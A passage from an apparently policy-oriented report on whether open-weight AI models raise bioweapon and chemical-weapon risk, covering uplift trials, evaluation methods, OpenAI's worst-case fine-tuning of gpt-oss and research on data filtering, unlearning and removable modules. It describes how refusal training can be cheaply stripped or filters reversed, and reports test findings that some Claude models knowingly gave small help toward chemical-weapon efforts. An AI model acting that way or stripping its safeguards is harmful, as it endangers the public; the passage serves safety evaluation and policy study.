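| Model raises the chance at every stage 1.42-fold | 1.4% |
| The same help at every stage, but controls block nine out of ten attempts to get materials | 0.14% |

A model that helps only with planning can't raise the overall chance more than about 3.3-fold here, even if it makes planning certain to succeed. Modest help at every stage has a larger effect, but a strong control at one stage can more than cancel that help. Real stages are not independent, because a capable person is likely to do well at several of them. The laboratory trial found no sign that the benefit multiplies across stages. It estimated a 1.32-fold uplift for completing all three core tasks, slightly below the figure for a typical single task, though the uncertainty is wide.

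Guerra and her colleagues at RAND proposed a strategy in August 2026 that puts obstacles at every stage. It contains nine measures in four parts:

- **Information:** Developers strengthen model safeguards, and the owners of the most sensitive biological data and tools give them only to verified scientists.
- **Materials:** Companies that make DNA and RNA to order screen requests, so that an attacker can't simply buy dangerous genetic material.
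- **Detection:** Real-time monitoring looks for early signs of misuse.
- **Response:** Governments become able to contain an attack quickly and identify who was responsible, which may deter people from trying.

Publishing a capable model's weights mainly weakens the first of these defences. It also removes one source of warning for the third, the developer's record of what users ask. Screening DNA orders works whether or not attackers have a model, unless the model helps them evade it. But this screening is still too unreliable to make up for the loss of model safeguards.

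Model safeguards would play a limited role even in a full strategy. Guerra says they "might stop a lone actor" but won't slow down a sophisticated state weapons programme, according to RAND. Against states, she expects early detection and the ability to identify the attacker to matter more. Her strategy therefore gives some support to a rule about novices, but it leaves open whether better screening could do the same job with less burden on the public.

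### Chemical weapons

All the uplift studies described above are about biology. The Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*, from October 2026, says that developers and government AI institutes now treat a major AI-assisted chemical attack as a credible concern too. There is less published evidence that a language model would help a novice carry out a chemical attack than there is for a biological one.

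The best-known chemical experiment used a specialised drug-discovery model, not a chatbot. In 2022 researchers reversed the model's purpose, and within six hours it proposed 40,000 potentially toxic molecules, some of them deadlier than known chemical weapons, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). But known chemical weapons are already deadly enough, and a longer list of candidates does not help a novice make one, handle it safely or spread it.

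More recently, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 were sometimes willing to misbehave when operating a computer. SOFX's *Anthropic safety report finds AI model assisted chemical weapon development in testing* reports that in tests this included "knowingly supporting, in small ways, efforts toward chemical weapon development". The finding concerns whether the models would refuse and doesn't measure how much they would help a novice build a weapon.

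Breivik's bomb suggests that some amateurs can do difficult chemistry without AI. This could mean that a model would add little, or that many people are close enough to success for modest help to matter. Only a trial in chemistry with a control group could show which is true, and the biology results can't replace it.

Chemical weapons also need different controls on materials, since DNA screening does nothing against them. Governments restrict certain toxic chemicals and their ingredients, inspect factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and ask sellers to report suspicious purchases. Many of the ingredients have ordinary industrial uses, so governments cannot simply ban them. Unlike a contagious virus, though, a chemical weapon must be made in larger amounts to kill more people, and larger purchases of ingredients are easier to notice.

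The likely number of deaths is therefore much smaller. In the earlier break-even calculation, 100 attackers, each with an added 0.1 percent chance of success, caused 100,000 expected deaths a year with a pandemic-scale weapon. If each success were instead as deadly as the cult Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo, they would cause 1.3 expected deaths a year. To justify withholding a model because of chemical weapons alone, its developer would need evidence of much greater uplift, or a good reason to think that novices could kill far more people than the cult did.

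## Whether tests before release can show that a model has crossed the tripwire

A rule based on the tripwire requires deciding whether a model has crossed it before releasing the weights. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues ran for eight weeks with 153 participants, and it still couldn't show whether novices using mid-2025 models had more or less than a 10 percent chance of success. Developers usually rely on quicker tests of something easier than the capability they worry about.

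### Karnofsky's ladder of tests

In his first paper on if-then commitments, Karnofsky describes four kinds of test, which the table lists from the cheapest to the one closest to a real attack.

| Test | What the testers do | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Question set | Put questions about biology or chemistry to the model, or to people using it | Much easier than making a weapon |
| Human stand-in | Let novices exchange messages with a human expert who plays a future model, and compare them with novices who have no adviser | Measures no actual model |
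| Laboratory proxy | Ask novices to use the model for harmless work that resembles the hardest parts of a weapons project | Slow and expensive |
| Idealised experiment | Ask novices to make and release the weapon, some with the model and some without | Would produce a real weapon |

Having a human expert stand in for the model shows where novices get stuck and when advice helps them. Testers can then turn the conversations into quick questions for a model, such as what has gone wrong in a photograph of someone's experiment. The method could also test the premise of the tripwire. If novices kept failing with a patient human expert advising them by chat, a model that only matched the expert would probably not help them succeed either. Karnofsky knew of efforts to run such experiments in 2024, but their details were not public.

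Question sets were by far the most common test when he wrote. The trial by Hong and colleagues was a laboratory proxy.

### Why failing an easy test reassures

A model that can't answer questions about virology is unlikely to be good at coaching someone through a weapons project. Coaching also takes other abilities, so a model that can answer the questions may still be far from the tripwire.

In this example, which uses invented numbers, testers think there is a 10 percent chance that a model has the tripwire capability. The table shows how much a test result should change that estimate.

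| Test | Chance of a pass if the model has the capability | Chance of a pass if it doesn't | Chance of the capability after a pass | Chance after a fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy question set | 98% | 70% | 13% | 0.7% |
| Much harder test | 90% | 10% | 50% | 1.2% |

A model that fails an easy test has almost certainly not crossed the tripwire, but passing is very weak evidence that it has. Easy tests were therefore useful when most models failed them. They became much less useful once leading models started to outscore expert virologists, because nearly every new model now passes.

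Failing a test is reassuring only if a capable model would have passed it. If refusals or clumsy prompting reduced a capable model's chance of passing from 98 to 70 percent, a fail on the easy test would leave the estimated chance that the model is capable unchanged at 10 percent. Karnofsky therefore wants experienced people to spend time getting the best performance they can out of a model. A pass can also mislead, because a model may have memorised similar questions from its training data.

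David Krueger, a machine-learning professor, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that an AI system is dangerous but "cannot show that it is safe". James Zhang's paper *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) quotes him and reports that, in the same month, Anthropic couldn't confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. The company also warned that ruling out its next threshold might soon be "difficult or impossible".

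Krueger is right about a strong model that passes the easy tests, and about any test in which the model might have done better with more effort. He is too pessimistic about a weak model that fails simple questions even after skilled people have tried hard to help it. His claim that tests can show danger needs qualifying, because only the hard tests come close to showing it.

### Limit evaluations

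Karnofsky introduced limit evaluations in December 2024 to prepare for models that pass all easier tests. He defines them as the hardest tests that someone could in principle carry out within a year or so. In the test for this tripwire, the model would have to coach a beginner from start to finish through harmless work as hard as making a weapon of mass destruction.

A model that passed the hardest practical tests might still lack the tripwire capability, because success in a controlled setting doesn't guarantee success outside it. Karnofsky argues that developers should still assume a strong possibility that the model has the capability and protect it accordingly, even at great cost.

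A limit evaluation is also useful before anyone runs it, as a standard for cheaper tests. If passing it requires a particular skill, a test showing that the model lacks that skill can rule the capability out.

The size of the experiment depends on how small a chance of success the testers want to exclude. If each novice using the model has a chance p of succeeding, the chance that all n of them fail is

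**(1 − p)ⁿ**

If each novice had a 10 percent chance of succeeding, the chance that all 29 would fail is about 4.7 percent. So if all 29 did fail, the testers could be fairly confident that the true chance of success was below 10 percent, the figure Karnofsky offers as an illustration. Ruling out a 1 percent chance with similar confidence would take 299 novices, and ruling out 0.1 percent would take about 3,000.

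In the earlier break-even calculation, an added 0.1 percent chance of success per attacker was enough to cause 100,000 expected deaths a year. A developer could feasibly test for a 10 percent chance of success, but a model might do that much expected harm through an effect too small for any realistic experiment to detect. The safe task would probably be easier than the whole attack, which gives some margin of unknown size.

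### Buffers

Because tests are imprecise, Karnofsky suggests a buffer, with protections starting when test results indicate that a model is near the tripwire, before anyone has shown that it has crossed it. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) finds this principle in the policies of leading developers, which commit them to test whether models are approaching dangerous thresholds. Anthropic used a buffer when it gave Claude Opus 4 stricter protections without having found that the model had crossed the threshold.

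An open model needs a wider safety margin than a closed one. The developer of a closed model can retest it when someone invents a better way to use it, so the margin only has to last until the next test. The margin on an open model has to last as long as anyone keeps the file. Suppose testers measure a 4 percent chance of success and the limit is 10 percent. If better tools and further training later tripled that chance to 12 percent, the model would be past the limit, and its developer could do nothing about it.

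The wider buffer also makes it more likely that a developer will withhold weights that were safe to publish.

### Testing what others could make of the model

Before 2025, developers of open models typically reported how often their models refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, which OpenAI published with its gpt-oss models in August 2025, points out that such figures describe only the released version, which an attacker can alter before using it.

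A regulator can't tell what a model knows from its test score if the model refuses to answer the questions. OpenAI found that the version of gpt-oss prepared for release scored zero on a written test about planning biological attacks because it refused to answer. After OpenAI trained the model to answer such questions and to do better at biology, it scored above the human expert baseline.

Others may also make a model more dangerous without meaning to. OpenAI notes that training a model for ordinary science could also give it dangerous abilities. Testing the original model once therefore doesn't show whether altered versions have crossed the tripwire, and sites such as Hugging Face distribute thousands of them. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) say in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that the computing power needed for fine-tuning makes this kind of testing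 hard to carry out at scale.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to make the larger of its two gpt-oss models as dangerous as it could before publishing the weights. It trained one version only to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without harming the model's general ability. Separately, it trained the original model to do better at biology while using a web browser, and mixed the anti-refusal material into that training. It also trained the model for hacking. OpenAI did not release any of the altered versions.

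OpenAI assumed the adversary would be a skilled team with good data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but unable to build a comparable model from scratch. It then compared the result with three open models (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking) and with a version of its closed model o3 that did not refuse requests. SecureBio helped run four further tests. The table gives the results for the version trained in biology.

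| Test | What it covers | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit Knowledge | Practical know-how that papers often leave out | One point better | Similar to Kimi K2 | n/a |
| ProtocolQA | Finding mistakes in laboratory instructions | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 | Below |
| Gryphon Free Response | Written questions about planning an attack | Worse | No clear difference from any of the three | Above |
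| TroubleshootingBench | Explaining unexpected experimental results | Worse | Clearly better than all three | Below |
| SecureBio's four tests, on average | Virology, molecular biology and related skills | Similar | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser | n/a |

Small differences in test scores should carry little weight. Zhang, citing the same study, reports that gpt-oss scored 1.2 percentage points below o3 on tacit knowledge and troubleshooting, and that the best models scored within five points of the estimated expert level.

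In OpenAI's own tests, the altered model generally scored below o3, which the company had judged to be below its High threshold. On most biology tests, at least one other open model already did about as well as gpt-oss, even without the extra training. OpenAI concluded that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance what was possible. These findings contributed to its decision to publish.

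The comparison gave extra training to gpt-oss but not to the other open models. This difference supports OpenAI's case, because the others might have come closer to gpt-oss with the same training. But the comparison didn't show how dangerous those models could become. If they were unsafe, a new model of the same ability would add little risk but would still be unsafe.

### What the comparison with o3 can show

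If OpenAI judged o3 correctly, the study is good evidence that gpt-oss was below the High threshold in August 2025, even after determined training, but weaker evidence that it was well below. METR (2025), which reviewed the study's methods, describes o3 as close to the threshold. Before gpt-oss came out, o3 had beaten the expert baselines on three of OpenAI's four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find errors in laboratory instructions, so the verdict on gpt-oss depended heavily on that one skill.

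Outsiders also cannot check how far o3 was from the High threshold. METR asked OpenAI for clear criteria for calling a model High, and OpenAI answered that it decides through a holistic process. OpenAI later said that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them, the reasons for them or how it had registered them. This leaves a lot of room for disagreement about whether o3 was past such thresholds, and Greenblatt guessed a 35 percent chance that it was.

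Equal ability would not mean equal danger either, because OpenAI could monitor and ban the users of o3 but can't do that with gpt-oss.

The study is also near the bottom of Karnofsky's ladder. In all eight biology tests a model answered questions, and no novice used gpt-oss in a laboratory. The training made the tests a better measure of what the model could do, but no more like a weapons project. OpenAI also did not report a separate test of help with chemical weapons in the study.

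METR's review was useful but limited. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. Of the six that METR had marked as urgent, it considers five done and one, on clear criteria, only partly addressed. METR's questions also helped improve the work. For example, OpenAI reran all the models on a corrected version of ProtocolQA because an earlier version had overestimated performance. But OpenAI would consider only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, METR needed OpenAI's approval to publish its report, and OpenAI did not ask METR whether releasing the weights was wise. METR says it removed one reference at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

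METR also notes that an adversary could build on someone else's modified version of gpt-oss. For example, a biology start-up might retrain the model heavily for its own purposes and publish the result. OpenAI treated this scenario as outside the scope of the test, although users of open models commonly build on each other's versions.

### How many developers test this way

Few developers of open models do anything comparable. In a review for RAND, *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) argue that most existing practices suit closed models and miss the distinct risks of open weights. They propose four criteria for "proportional evaluation" (PE1 to PE4) and apply them to 37 families of open models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four, and most met none.

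This count measures testing, so it doesn't show that the other 36 families were dangerous. But if governments made release conditional on meeting all four criteria, nearly every developer of open models would have to change how it tests. Cost is part of the difficulty. OpenAI could simulate an adversary with a million dollars to spend on computing because it had the staff and machines, which many smaller developers lack.

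### Describing the attacker in advance

A test result also depends on what kind of attacker the testers have in mind. Zhang, whose paper began as a master's project at Tsinghua University, argues that developers often leave this vague, so their results are hard to interpret or compare. He wants them to describe the attacker before testing, as medical researchers publish a plan before a trial. The attacker profile he proposes has six attributes, each with several levels drawn from research on terrorism, biosecurity and computer security.

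The table applies his attributes to the attacker in Karnofsky's tripwire and to the adversary in OpenAI's study.

| Attribute | Karnofsky's attacker | OpenAI's adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Not specified | Expert in training AI models |
| Prior domain knowledge | College education, no deep expertise in weapons | Able to collect specialised data |
| Organisational capacity | Not specified | Not specified |
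| Operational infrastructure | Basic laboratory equipment | Strong systems for training models |
| Financial capacity | Perhaps $50,000 | At least $1 million for computing |
| Time horizon | Perhaps six months | Not specified |

OpenAI's adversary alters the model, while Karnofsky's attacker uses it. The same group could do both, but a skilled team might also publish an altered model that a novice then downloads. A full test for an open model would therefore need two profiles, one to decide how much training the testers should do and another to decide who should try to use the altered model. OpenAI did the training thoroughly, but it treated the model's scores as an upper bound on what a novice could get from it and did not measure what a novice would get.

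Describing the attacker in advance would also make it harder for a developer to explain away a bad result. If a model helped biology graduates but not complete beginners, a company that had left "novice" undefined could count only the beginners as novices. METR makes a similar suggestion about thresholds: ideally, a developer would publish them and keep them the same from one model to the next, but as a compromise it could show updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins.

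Zhang's scheme requires someone to decide which attackers matter and how much risk from each is acceptable, which he leaves largely to future work. A precise profile can also create false confidence, because a real attacker may have an unusual mix of skills. Anders Breivik would have looked harmless if judged on prior domain knowledge, but he taught himself difficult chemistry.

### Whether current open models have reached the tripwire

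No published test shows that any open-weight model has crossed Karnofsky's tripwire, or that the strongest ones are safely below it. Government institutes have tested several of the strongest, but mostly for hacking. The table covers four leading models of 2026.

| Model | Published outside tests | Published test of biological weapons-related ability |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | General ability and hacking | None known |
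| GLM-5.2 | General ability, hacking, refusals and some biology | SaferAI's comparison with closed models |
| Kimi K3 | Hacking | None known |
| GLM-5.3 | Attempts to weaken its refusals, by Anthropic | None known |

The closest thing to an answer is the nonprofit SaferAI's comparison of GLM-5.2, which Z.AI published in June 2026, with two closed models, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. GLM-5.2 trailed them by a few months in hacking and biology, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The model refused none of the biology tasks, all of which could serve legitimate or harmful purposes. This suggests that useful biological ability is already public, but completing such tasks falls far short of coaching a novice through an entire project.

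The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, also tested GLM-5.2 on biology questions. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) says this test "assesses compliance and detail, not accuracy". GLM-5.2 answered more of the sensitive questions than American models did, and in more detail, but it answered fewer than the other Chinese models tested. Because a detailed answer can be wrong, the result shows how willing the model is to help, not how useful that help would be. CAISI did not test a version with the refusals removed.

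CAISI's general science tests give a rough idea of the models' ability. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, the open models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 91.4 and 90.4 percent, while Claude Opus 4.8 scored 90.9 percent. On a set of science olympiad problems, the two open models scored about five points below Opus 4.8. These tests don't measure weapons ability, but the results make it hard to argue that the open models lack the basic knowledge.

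CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) jointly tested Kimi K3 on hacking. They found that it could attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself once someone had given it access, The Decoder reports. They also found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting such attacks, according to TechInformed. Neither institute seems to have published a biological result for Kimi K3, and Z.AI's model card for GLM-5.3 contains no biological results. The institutes may have run biological tests privately, since publishing details could help an attacker.

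Without direct tests, the best available estimate of an open model's capability is based on how far open models trail closed ones. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier in general ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025.

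OpenAI first treated a model as High for biological risk in July 2025. If open models lag by eight months in biology as well, they would have reached that level by about March 2026, before Z.AI released GLM-5.2. CAISI's overall comparison also suggests this, since CAISI rates GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, a successor to the GPT-5 reasoning model that OpenAI had also treated as High. Developers of these newer open models probably can't offer the reassurance that OpenAI gave for gpt-oss, that it was no better than o3.

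But OpenAI treated those closed models as High only as a precaution, and the evidence on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 is probably no more conclusive. A rule that restricts any model whose developer can't rule out the capability would probably have kept both private, while a rule that restricts only models with a demonstrated capability would have allowed both releases on the public evidence. Guerra's more reassuring view in August, which Owens reports, is an expert's judgement, not the result of a published test of these models. She also told RAND that the risk of a complete attack is "really hard" to test, so researchers rely on snapshots of parts of it.

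Anyone with enough computing power can download these models and run a study like OpenAI's on them, but outside testers usually begin only after release. CAISI finished its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 8 July, 22 days after the weights came out, and published it nine days later. The American government's new voluntary programme for testing models before release is unlikely to change this. MacCarthy (2026) writes in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* that the programme apparently leaves out both American and Chinese open models. Testing Kimi K3 for biological capability now would be too late to keep its weights private, but it would show the developers of the next open model how much danger further training can add.

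## Whether safeguards can be built into public weights

If safeguards could survive publication, much of the conflict over open weights would disappear, because a developer could publish a model that was useful for nearly everything except making weapons. RAND's researchers find that the safeguards of open-weight models are currently cheap to remove. Efforts to make them last differ mainly in whether they suppress dangerous knowledge after a model has learned it or stop the model from learning it.

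### What refusal training leaves behind

A language model gets most of its knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict the next word in a very large collection of text. If the collection includes virology papers, the model learns virology. The developer then uses a much smaller set of examples to teach the model how to behave, which includes refusing dangerous requests.

Refusal training changes how a model responds to a question about a dangerous virus, but it mostly leaves the knowledge needed for an answer in place, so someone who gets past the training doesn't have to teach the model that knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, cites an argument by Jain and colleagues that safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has.

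### Unlearning and tamper-resistant training

Developers use unlearning to try to suppress the knowledge itself. One method is circuit breaking, in which the developer trains a finished model so that text on a dangerous subject produces scrambled internal signals, while other text produces the usual ones. In some forms of tamper-resistant training, the developer also simulates an attacker who tries to restore the suppressed knowledge, and adjusts the model until those attempts work poorly.

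Researchers who propose such defences often report that they withstand hostile retraining on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, the survey by Casper and colleagues, reports that the best have lasted only several hundred steps in tests by other researchers. A step is one adjustment of the weights, usually based on a batch of examples. Part of the discrepancy may come from the units, because 10,000 examples is only 625 steps at 16 examples a step.

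Researchers usually train a defence against a narrow class of attacks, and a defence that withstands those may fail against others. Small changes in how an attacker retrains the model can also determine whether the defence holds, and the field has no standard set of tests. Because an attacker needs only one practical method that works, defenders who test against a few attacks will tend to overestimate a defence's strength.

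Defences that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency. Rathi and Radford (2026) argue in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a model has it, because models don't store knowledge in a way that lets one subject be removed cleanly.

### Deep Ignorance

The alternative is to leave the dangerous material out of the training data. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. All had the same design and trained on 550 billion tokens (words or parts of words), but some used filtered text.

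The filter flagged documents containing at least two terms from a list drawn from scientific papers on biology that could be used for good or harm. In the strict version, the researchers discarded every flagged document, about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of pretraining. In a looser version, a small language model checked the flagged documents for the final phase and kept the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1 percent as much computing as training.

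O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with multiple-choice questions about weapons-related biology from the WMDP benchmark. Always picking the longest answer scored 46 percent, compared with 25 percent for chance, so the researchers dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a harder version in which the model judged each answer separately, on which the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

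They then retrained the filtered models on text about the missing subjects. The models resisted relearning the material for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times what safeguards added after training withstood. Retraining on unrelated text did not restore the knowledge, although it quickly made circuit breaking ineffective. But relearning still took far less work than the original training, which used about 1,800 times as many tokens as those 300 million.

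The main weakness is that a filtered model can use information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models answered them well when given the relevant abstract. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no combination of defences stopped an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied documents.

O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find a document to give the model could also read it, so the model may add little. This argument is weaker for novices, who may need help to find the right paper and understand it. Human experts search the literature better than beginners do, and models with more expertise may also search better than those with less, but Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

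O'Brien and colleagues also taught their models false information about the dangerous subjects. This didn't improve on filtering, and it often raised the models' scores on the weapons-related questions, perhaps because even false text made them more familiar with biology.

*Deep Ignorance* is the best evidence so far that a safeguard in the weights can resist serious retraining, but it covers small models that were weaker than other open models of their size. None had the training that turns a model into a chatbot, and the questions tested factual knowledge, not the ability to coach a beginner. The researchers acknowledge that better attacks could probably extract more from the models than theirs did.

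### Evidence from other models

No published study seems to have repeated the whole experiment on a model above 6.9 billion parameters. The nearest evidence is a study of OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose larger version has about 120 billion parameters. Casper and colleagues report that the study found one form of filtering ineffective. They suspect that success depends on the details of the filtering, which are hard to compare because developers rarely publish how much text they removed.

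Studies of smaller models in 2026 had mixed results. Rathi and Radford trained models of up to 1.8 billion parameters, which are too weak to show dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They tested filtering out individual tokens and filtering out whole documents. With token filtering, their largest model was as poor at medicine as an unfiltered one trained with about one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. Both methods worked better on larger models.

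A wider gap in knowledge may be no harder to close. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medical documents from the training data and measured how much medical text a filtered model then needed to predict such text as well as an unfiltered one. The amount fell slightly, from 130,000 tokens to 100,000, as the models grew from 113 million to about 1 billion parameters.

Glarou and Jaggi also tested a way to strengthen the filter. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they added one that made the model worse at predicting some of the medical text they had removed. This raised the amount of retraining needed to 2.09 million tokens in the largest model, about 20 times as much as with filtering alone. In the smallest model the increase was only threefold, so the method may work better in larger models. But 2.09 million tokens is about 0.01 percent of the model's original training.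 When they retrained the model for longer, the method's advantage over token filtering on medical questions disappeared.

In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that someone with suitable training text and the skill to use it could reverse the *Deep Ignorance* filter for less than $100 of computing. The researchers, several of them from the UK AI Security Institute, also filtered virus proteins out of the training data for specialised biological models with up to 3 billion parameters. Restoring the lost performance cost more for larger models, but only about $80 for the largest.

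*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (Rosati, Carbo and colleagues, 2026) challenges the *Deep Ignorance* result more directly. It argues that a model that lacks information at release will not necessarily be slow to relearn it.

### Removable modules

Filtering produces one model with a fixed set of abilities. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2026) describes a method called gradient-routed auxiliary modules (GRAM), which keeps sensitive knowledge in parts of the model that a developer can remove. AE Studio, a technology company, worked on the method with Anthropic.

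The researchers divided the training text into a general core and four special subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which represented a company's private code. Each layer of the model had a large shared block and a small module for each special subject. When the model trained on a virology paper, the virology module always changed, but the shared blocks changed only about half the time. Most virology-specific knowledge therefore ended up in the virology module. Deleting that module removed much of the model's ability in virology and left its other abilities largely intact.

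In an 800-million-parameter model, GRAM matched separate models trained on filtered data, both on the abilities it kept and on those it removed. Filtering would have required a separate training run for each of the five combinations of subjects tested, while GRAM required one run for all five. In further tests on models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, GRAM's results stayed close to those of filtering.

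GRAM also worked better than filtering when half the training text had no subject label. A filter lets unlabelled virology papers through, and the model learns from them. In GRAM, once a module has specialised, it seems to absorb much of what the model learns from similar unlabelled text. In this test, the filtered models did as well on the "removed" subjects as an ordinary model trained with 85 percent of the computing power, compared with 60 percent for GRAM. The improvement matters because no developer can label trillions of words perfectly, but 60 percent still means that a good deal of the knowledge stays in the model.

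Roland and colleagues tested durability only mildly, retraining their models on about half a million tokens for each removed subject, roughly one six-hundredth of the amount used in *Deep Ignorance*. They describe this as a limited adversary and expect that an attacker with much more data or computing power could partly recover what was removed. The studies also measured different things, as the table shows.

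| Study | Largest model, in parameters | Knowledge removed | Retraining, in tokens | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion | Biology related to weapons | About 300 million | Most that the researchers tried |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter alone | 1 billion | Medicine | 100,000 | Enough to match an unfiltered model on medical text |
| Glarou and Jaggi, filter and suppression | 1 billion | Medicine | 2.09 million | Enough to match an unfiltered model on medical text |
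| Roland and colleagues | 5 billion | Virology and other subjects | About 500,000 | Fixed amount for every model |

A developer could delete the virology module before publishing the weights and keep the complete model for vetted laboratories. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement, Amodei mentioned this research as a possible way to make open weights safer. The researchers don't know whether the separation would hold in a frontier model or survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a summary of *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, they call the work preliminary and say Anthropic has not applied it to its production models.

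### What legitimate biology would lose

Vaccine laboratories need some of the same knowledge as weapon makers, so a filter that removes this knowledge will also make a model less useful to honest researchers. *Deep Ignorance* found that filtering did no visible harm to unrelated abilities. O'Brien and colleagues tested harmless biology with high-school and college questions, but left out virology and medical genetics because those subjects overlapped too much with the weapons-related test. Their results therefore show little about what a virologist would lose, and they admit that their filters discarded more data than necessary.

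Anthropic's filtering experiment found no significant drop in general knowledge, coding or prose, but it did not establish how far a developer can separate dangerous science from useful science. The medical experiments give some idea of how much filtering harms related subjects. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest model, filtering out medical documents raised the error on biology questions about a third as much as it raised the error on medical questions. Performance on other subjects barely fell. Rathi and Radford found that, for the same loss of medical knowledge, removing individual tokens harmed biology performance less than removing whole documents.

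Maiwald and colleagues studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text, which scientists use to predict how a mutation will affect a protein. Removing virus proteins from the training data made the largest model noticeably worse at these predictions for viruses but left it about the same for everything else. The clearest decline was for retroviruses, the family that includes HIV. On a more basic test, predicting missing parts of a protein, most of the decline was for human viruses that are not on the researchers' list of especially dangerous pathogens. The filter thus made the model less useful for ordinary medical research, and much of its effect was on viruses other than those that cause the most concern.

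Casper and colleagues conclude from the research so far that filtering a whole scientific field out of a model's training data can produce a durable safeguard, but filtering out only a niche topic within that field does not. A model may infer the missing topic from related material. If that pattern holds, the longest-lasting filters will also make models least useful to biologists.

Anthropic calls filtering "a blunt instrument" because a biosecurity laboratory that needed advanced virology would require a separately trained model, and training a second frontier model would be prohibitively expensive. Modules could solve that problem for laboratories the developer approves. A small laboratory without approval could use the filtered model and supply its own papers, but an attacker could do the same. Guerra, of RAND, says safeguards will work only if they leave models useful for beneficial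 research.

### How much resistance would be enough

Casper and colleagues accept that anyone with enough data and computing power can undo any safeguard in public weights. A developer can only increase the amount needed, and Casper and colleagues say it isn't clear whether this can ever become a meaningful barrier.

A rule based on the tripwire would not need an exception for models with strong safeguards. If a filtered model stays below the tripwire after a worst-case fine-tuning test, the developer can publish the weights. The rule has to specify how much the testers may spend, and it should explicitly allow them to give the model search tools and documents, since an attacker would have both.

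The attacker budgets discussed so far are much larger than current safeguards can withstand. Karnofsky's attacker has perhaps $50,000, which is 500 times the estimated cost of reversing the *Deep Ignorance* filter. OpenAI assumed an adversary with at least $1 million for computing, which is at least 10,000 times the cost of reversing the filter. A larger model would cost more to retrain, but Karnofsky's attacker could still afford it. If the cost rose in proportion to size and the amount of text stayed the same, retraining a model 100 times as large would cost up to $10,000. The larger budget is the better standard for open weights, because novices can download a model that a skilled team has altered.

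Computing also gets cheaper, while the published file stays the same. If the cost of undoing a safeguard starts at C₀ and halves every h years, then after t years it is

**C₀ ÷ 2^(t/h)**

Suppose that undoing a safeguard costs $1 million at release and that the cost halves every year, an invented rate. The cost would fall below $50,000 in a little over four years, or in almost nine if it halved every two years. A safeguard that only just passed the test at release would therefore protect the public for a limited time, which is another reason for the lower thresholds that Tse and colleagues recommend for open models.

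Data and skill may be better barriers than computing. Someone trying to restore missing knowledge has to know which texts would teach it, and a novice usually wouldn't. Casper and colleagues consider it unclear how much of an obstacle this is. Published papers cover general virology, but detailed records of failed experiments, which would help a model coach a beginner, are probably harder to find. An experiment could measure how much skill matters by giving teams with different levels of expertise the same filtered model and budget.

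On present evidence, no safeguard in the weights is strong enough to justify publishing a model that would otherwise be well past the tripwire. Filtering the pretraining data is more promising for a model that would otherwise end up close to the tripwire, because it takes little computing and might keep the model below the threshold. But the developer has to choose the filter before pretraining, when it can only guess how capable the model will be. If the finished model fails its test, the developer would have to either retrain it from the start with a better filter or keep the weights private.

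## What would be lost if the most capable models stayed closed

When a developer keeps one model's weights private, people can still study, adapt and run the models that are already public. Under the proposal, the public would therefore lose only what a model above the tripwire would have added to the open models still available. In the earlier break-even calculation, this loss is B − B′, the benefit of public weights minus the part that other kinds of access would preserve.

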